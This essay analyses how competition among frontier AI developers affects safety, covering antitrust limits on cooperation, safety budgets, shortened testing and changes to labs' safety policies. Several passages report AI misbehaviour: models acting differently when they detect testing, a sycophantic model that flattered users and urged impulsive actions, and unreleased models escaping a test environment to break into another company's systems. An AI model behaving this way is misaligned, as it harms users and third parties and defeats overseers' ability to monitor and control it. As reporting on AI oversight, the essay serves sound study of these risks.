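*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers could cooperate. They could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses, share safety methods, pool computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of these carry a much higher risk of breaking antitrust law than others.

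American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply this more lenient test to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Participants who notify the government in advance also usually avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can otherwise claim.

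Joint testing and sharing accident reports therefore look fairly safe legally, provided that companies don't also exchange prices or product plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information. Altman is probably right that such work need not wait for an antitrust waiver.

Amodei's caution makes more sense for talks about a joint slowdown, because an agreement to develop models more slowly limits what rivals offer their customers. The research act is unlikely to protect such an agreement, since it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' separate research. The same problem could affect OpenAI's 30 November proposal that it and other developers share limits on their systems' capabilities.

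A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public. Developers could argue that a short pause after a failed safety test is different, since they would still be free to compete on everything else. Gan similarly suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But developers can't be sure a court would agree.

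Uncertainty about antitrust law can by itself prevent useful cooperation. Felstead argues that companies may avoid working together even if their fear of the law is mistaken. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety were allowed. That December, the two federal antitrust agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

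Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is less likely than an exemption to shelter a cartel, and it would probably be enough for joint testing. But it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the government has said it will not.

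Developers can seek a joint slowdown more safely by asking the government to impose it. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. A law could also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement, and an agency could inspect them all and punish violations.

Critics warn that such a law could mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. Lehane proposes applying safety requirements only to the few well-funded developers of the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups the cost. A limit on capabilities could still reduce competition among those developers, leaving their customers with weaker products or higher prices. Whether the gain in safety would justify this depends on how dangerous the race is, and a legislature is better placed than a group of competitors to decide that for the public.

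## What developers have spent and changed under competition

If the market rewards safety, a developer would maintain or raise its safety spending when a rival catches up, because safety is one way to keep customers. If competition erodes safety, a developer that is falling behind would shorten its safety tests and weaken its commitments.

These predictions are hard to tell apart because a fast-growing company can spend more on safety every year while giving it a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If safety research had started with 2% of that computing power and grown tenfold, its share would have dropped to about 1.2%. The share matters more if the danger grows with a company's computing power, and the total matters more if safety research mainly needs a certain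 number of good experiments.

### Evidence on safety budgets

No leading developer regularly publishes what it spends on safety. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to invest less time and money in managing risks than they otherwise would. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, likewise says that the pace of development can push companies to prioritize speed over risk management, and that companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves. These statements are about incentives, and neither report's summary gives a figure for any company's safety spending.

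Bengio and colleagues describe more safety activity. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks that explain how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several also added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most of this was voluntary. But testing became harder because models more often detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A company that tests for as long as before may therefore learn less.

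Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to judge from titles which of the companies' research was about safety. The author warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI or Anthropic this way, because DeepMind's list is an index of papers and the others' are mostly posts on company websites. A company can also publish its safety research and keep its capability research secret, which would make safety's share look larger than it is.

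Data on staff numbers are incomplete too. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. It grew while DeepMind was competing intensely with OpenAI, which is evidence against the simplest version of the erosion argument. But DeepMind was also hiring in other areas, and the team did not say what share of the company's researchers it made up.

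Spending on safety is even harder to trace. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would come to about $100 million, but the true share could be several times larger or smaller.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20%.

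OpenAI set the team's computing budget every quarter, as it did for every other team, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had ever defined the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 total in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

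The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI puts the company's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips. That would have been roughly 5% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. On the reading of 5% a year, it would have been 0.3% in 2025. (These are rough figures, since "secured" might also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

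Competition only partly explains what happened to the team. Jan Leike, who led it with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is what the erosion argument predicts. But five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence inside the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. A team whose leader had just tried to remove the chief executive might have struggled for resources even at a company without competitors.

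OpenAI's leaders replied that they would focus more on testing the models they were building and less on theories about future ones. Testing a model before launch can prevent an embarrassing failure that customers would notice. Any benefits from the Superalignment team's research would have come later and gone partly to OpenAI's rivals.

OpenAI's newest figure is also 20%, but of a different total. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as those models use for the monitored work. OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total computing power goes to monitored work. If the share were a fifth, monitoring would add about 4% of the total. Monitoring is still a continuing expense, and OpenAI took on much of it in the summer of 2026, when its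 revenue was lower than Anthropic's.

### Less time for tests

The clearest signs of erosion are in testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, including less than a week for some testers of o3. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

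In July 2024, the *Washington Post* had reported something similar about GPT-4o. Its sources said the team that tested for catastrophic risks had to fit its work into about a week so that OpenAI could keep its May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. These accounts from OpenAI's own people and testers support part of what the Raine family alleges in court.

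These figures don't all measure the same thing. Six months was the whole period between GPT-4's training and its release, while a week was how long particular testers had with a nearly finished model. OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests faster. An automated test can cover in an afternoon what used to take a person weeks, though it would probably miss the kind of problem the GPT-4 tester found after two months.

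Some developers also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the early version experimental, and published its first, short safety document about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish a report for Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model, so timely publication was evidently possible under the same competition.

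When a company publishes a safety report late, the first buyers have to choose a model without the information they would need to reward a safer one, even though the company may have tested on time.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

When Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it made the strongest promise of any leading developer, and the promise did not depend on what rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

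Anthropic had already adjusted the policy several times. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because staff had been testing so often that the quality of the tests suffered. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that insider theft added little to the specific risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but the timing made it look as if the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

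On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the unconditional promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

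The company's reason for promising less is very close to the argument that Askell and colleagues made at OpenAI in 2019.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had expected to be able to tell when a model became dangerous, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is out before they finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards it would need for future models may be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. A study by the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority attacks is "currently not possible".

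The company was blunter about rivals in its statements to the press. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement that cites "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

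The new policy makes some promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if it has to |
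| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

*The first two promises apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.*

In terms of the 2019 game, Anthropic's old promise amounted to cooperating whatever its rival did, and its new one amounts to cooperating if the rival does. The new promise has some merit because a rival that is careful gets the same from Anthropic in return. Under the old one, a rival gained nothing by being careful, since Anthropic had promised to be careful anyway.

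The new promise requires Anthropic to have "strong evidence" about all its close competitors, but Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. The promise may therefore seldom take effect. The old promise would have mattered most when another developer is racing (the last row of the table), and in that case the new policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

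Critics mostly objected to the broken promise itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it went back on its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't keep its own. Such doubts also make it harder for rivals to trust one another. A board member defended the change as an end to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to get loose once he heard the sirens. Similarly, a promise to pause is most useful when pausing has become expensive.

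The company's own explanation of the episode supports the erosion view. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic was not losing ground in February 2026. Late in 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, had estimated Anthropic's share of the business market at 40%, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The new policy dropped a promise that might have made Anthropic lose the race later. But three days after announcing it, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and kept two restrictions, which immediately lost it a contract.

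Anthropic says parts of its old policy worked. The policy pushed the company to build filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is decent evidence for a race to the top, as long as the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic says the cost of its filters was reasonable but that the cost of future safeguards may not be.

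Competitors' policies also contain escape clauses. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### OpenAI's code red

In early December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to very good reviews. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, report that the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November, the second monthly drop of the year. If competition ever erodes safety, it should do so in a situation like this.

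OpenAI told staff in the memo to concentrate on ChatGPT for eight weeks and postpone other projects. The Associated Press (2025) lists advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse as postponed. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds the video generator Sora. None of these projects is safety work. OpenAI mostly gave up future income, including several products it was counting on to break even by 2030.

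GPT-5.2 must have been largely finished before the code red memo, though OpenAI released it only about ten days afterward. Fidji Simo, who then ran the company's applications, said the extra resources had helped but that the model had been in the works for months, and Fortune (2025) reports that some customers had been trying it for several weeks. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for more time to improve the model, but doesn't say they were worried about safety.

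OpenAI had declared code reds before, in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Claude. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares one whenever it wants everyone to focus on a single goal.

The more worrying part of the memo was Altman's wish to improve ChatGPT by making "better use of user signals", as reported in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had blamed a signal of that kind for the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that this version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour can put people's mental health at risk. Training harder on what users like may bring some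 of this behaviour back, even if a company cuts no safety tests.

The pressure began before Gemini 3. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "code orange" in October 2025. He told staff that competition was stronger than ever and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In this case the company saw safety and popularity as in conflict, which counts against the view that customers reward safety.

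There is no good evidence that OpenAI's code red took staff or computing power away from safety, though it may have done so without anyone reporting it. The documented effect of competition in this case was a change in OpenAI's goals for its product.

### Delays and limited releases in 2026

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 even though it had fallen behind Anthropic, which suggests that competition does not always erode safety. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) cites reports that by August Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman acknowledged "missteps".

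OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and restored access for a limited group.

In a more serious failure, unreleased models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also moved risky work into more isolated environments. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes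 that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Altman, quoted by thezvi, said at the time that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no figure. Lehane mentions another lasting change, an alignment test that OpenAI's new model Astra had to pass before more of the company's staff could use it.

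The restraint had limits. On 7 August OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and on 3 September it released the model to the public. Those four weeks were much longer than the week GPT-4o had, but still a short time to become confident about a model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

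Anthropic also held a model back. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It gave access to selected companies and organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause less than two months earlier, but this had evidently not stopped it from being careful. However, a developer gives up less with a limited release to large companies than with no release, because those companies can pay for the model and are likely to talk about it.

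GPT-4o is a smaller case. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that OpenAI retired it in early 2026 partly because the company had trouble containing the model's potential for harm. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it on a given day, so OpenAI had little to lose by retiring it. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, when many more people wanted it.

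All these cases involve dangers that had become hard to ignore. A model had broken into another company's systems, shown that it could find flaws in widely used software, or prompted lawsuits. Such dangers threaten the developer with liability and lost customers, so even a company that cared only about profit might well slow down in response. By contrast, the Superalignment team worked on problems that had not happened yet, and its requests for chips went unanswered.

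### Other explanations

Regulation may account for some of the improvement. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on it. Developers that publish their reports on time this year may be obeying the law, which makes this year hard to compare with 2025, when they would have been responding to customers or acting on their own principles.

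The same law could also explain some weaker promises, because a company that fails to follow its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million. The penalty probably isn't why Anthropic changed its policy, since Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, and $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of pausing.

Leaders' convictions also matter, since companies that face much the same competition behave differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. But conviction was not enough for OpenAI to keep its 20% promise. The announcement of the promise warned of AI "going rogue", and there's no reason to think OpenAI's leaders were insincere, but they still had to choose each quarter between the team's requests and everyone else's.

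Falling costs could make spending a poor measure of safety. Anthropic's first filters against questions about weapons added about 24% to the computing power needed to answer users. In January 2026 the company described a new version that added about 1%. A developer that switched to the new version would spend far less on this protection without becoming less safe. A shorter test may likewise be a better one, but both changes would look like erosion to someone who saw only the budget.

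Outsiders also rely heavily on what companies and their staff choose to reveal. Developers announce the safeguards they add but seldom the ones they drop, which makes their record look better than it is. Cuts become public mostly through former employees and anonymous sources, who are more likely to speak if they are unhappy, and this biases the record in the other direction. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares in the company if they criticized it, so earlier cuts there may never have become public. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could fill some of the gaps.

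None of these developers has published a safety budget yet, and SB 53 doesn't require one. OpenAI has given an unusually specific figure for monitoring, but only as a fifth of a total it has not disclosed.
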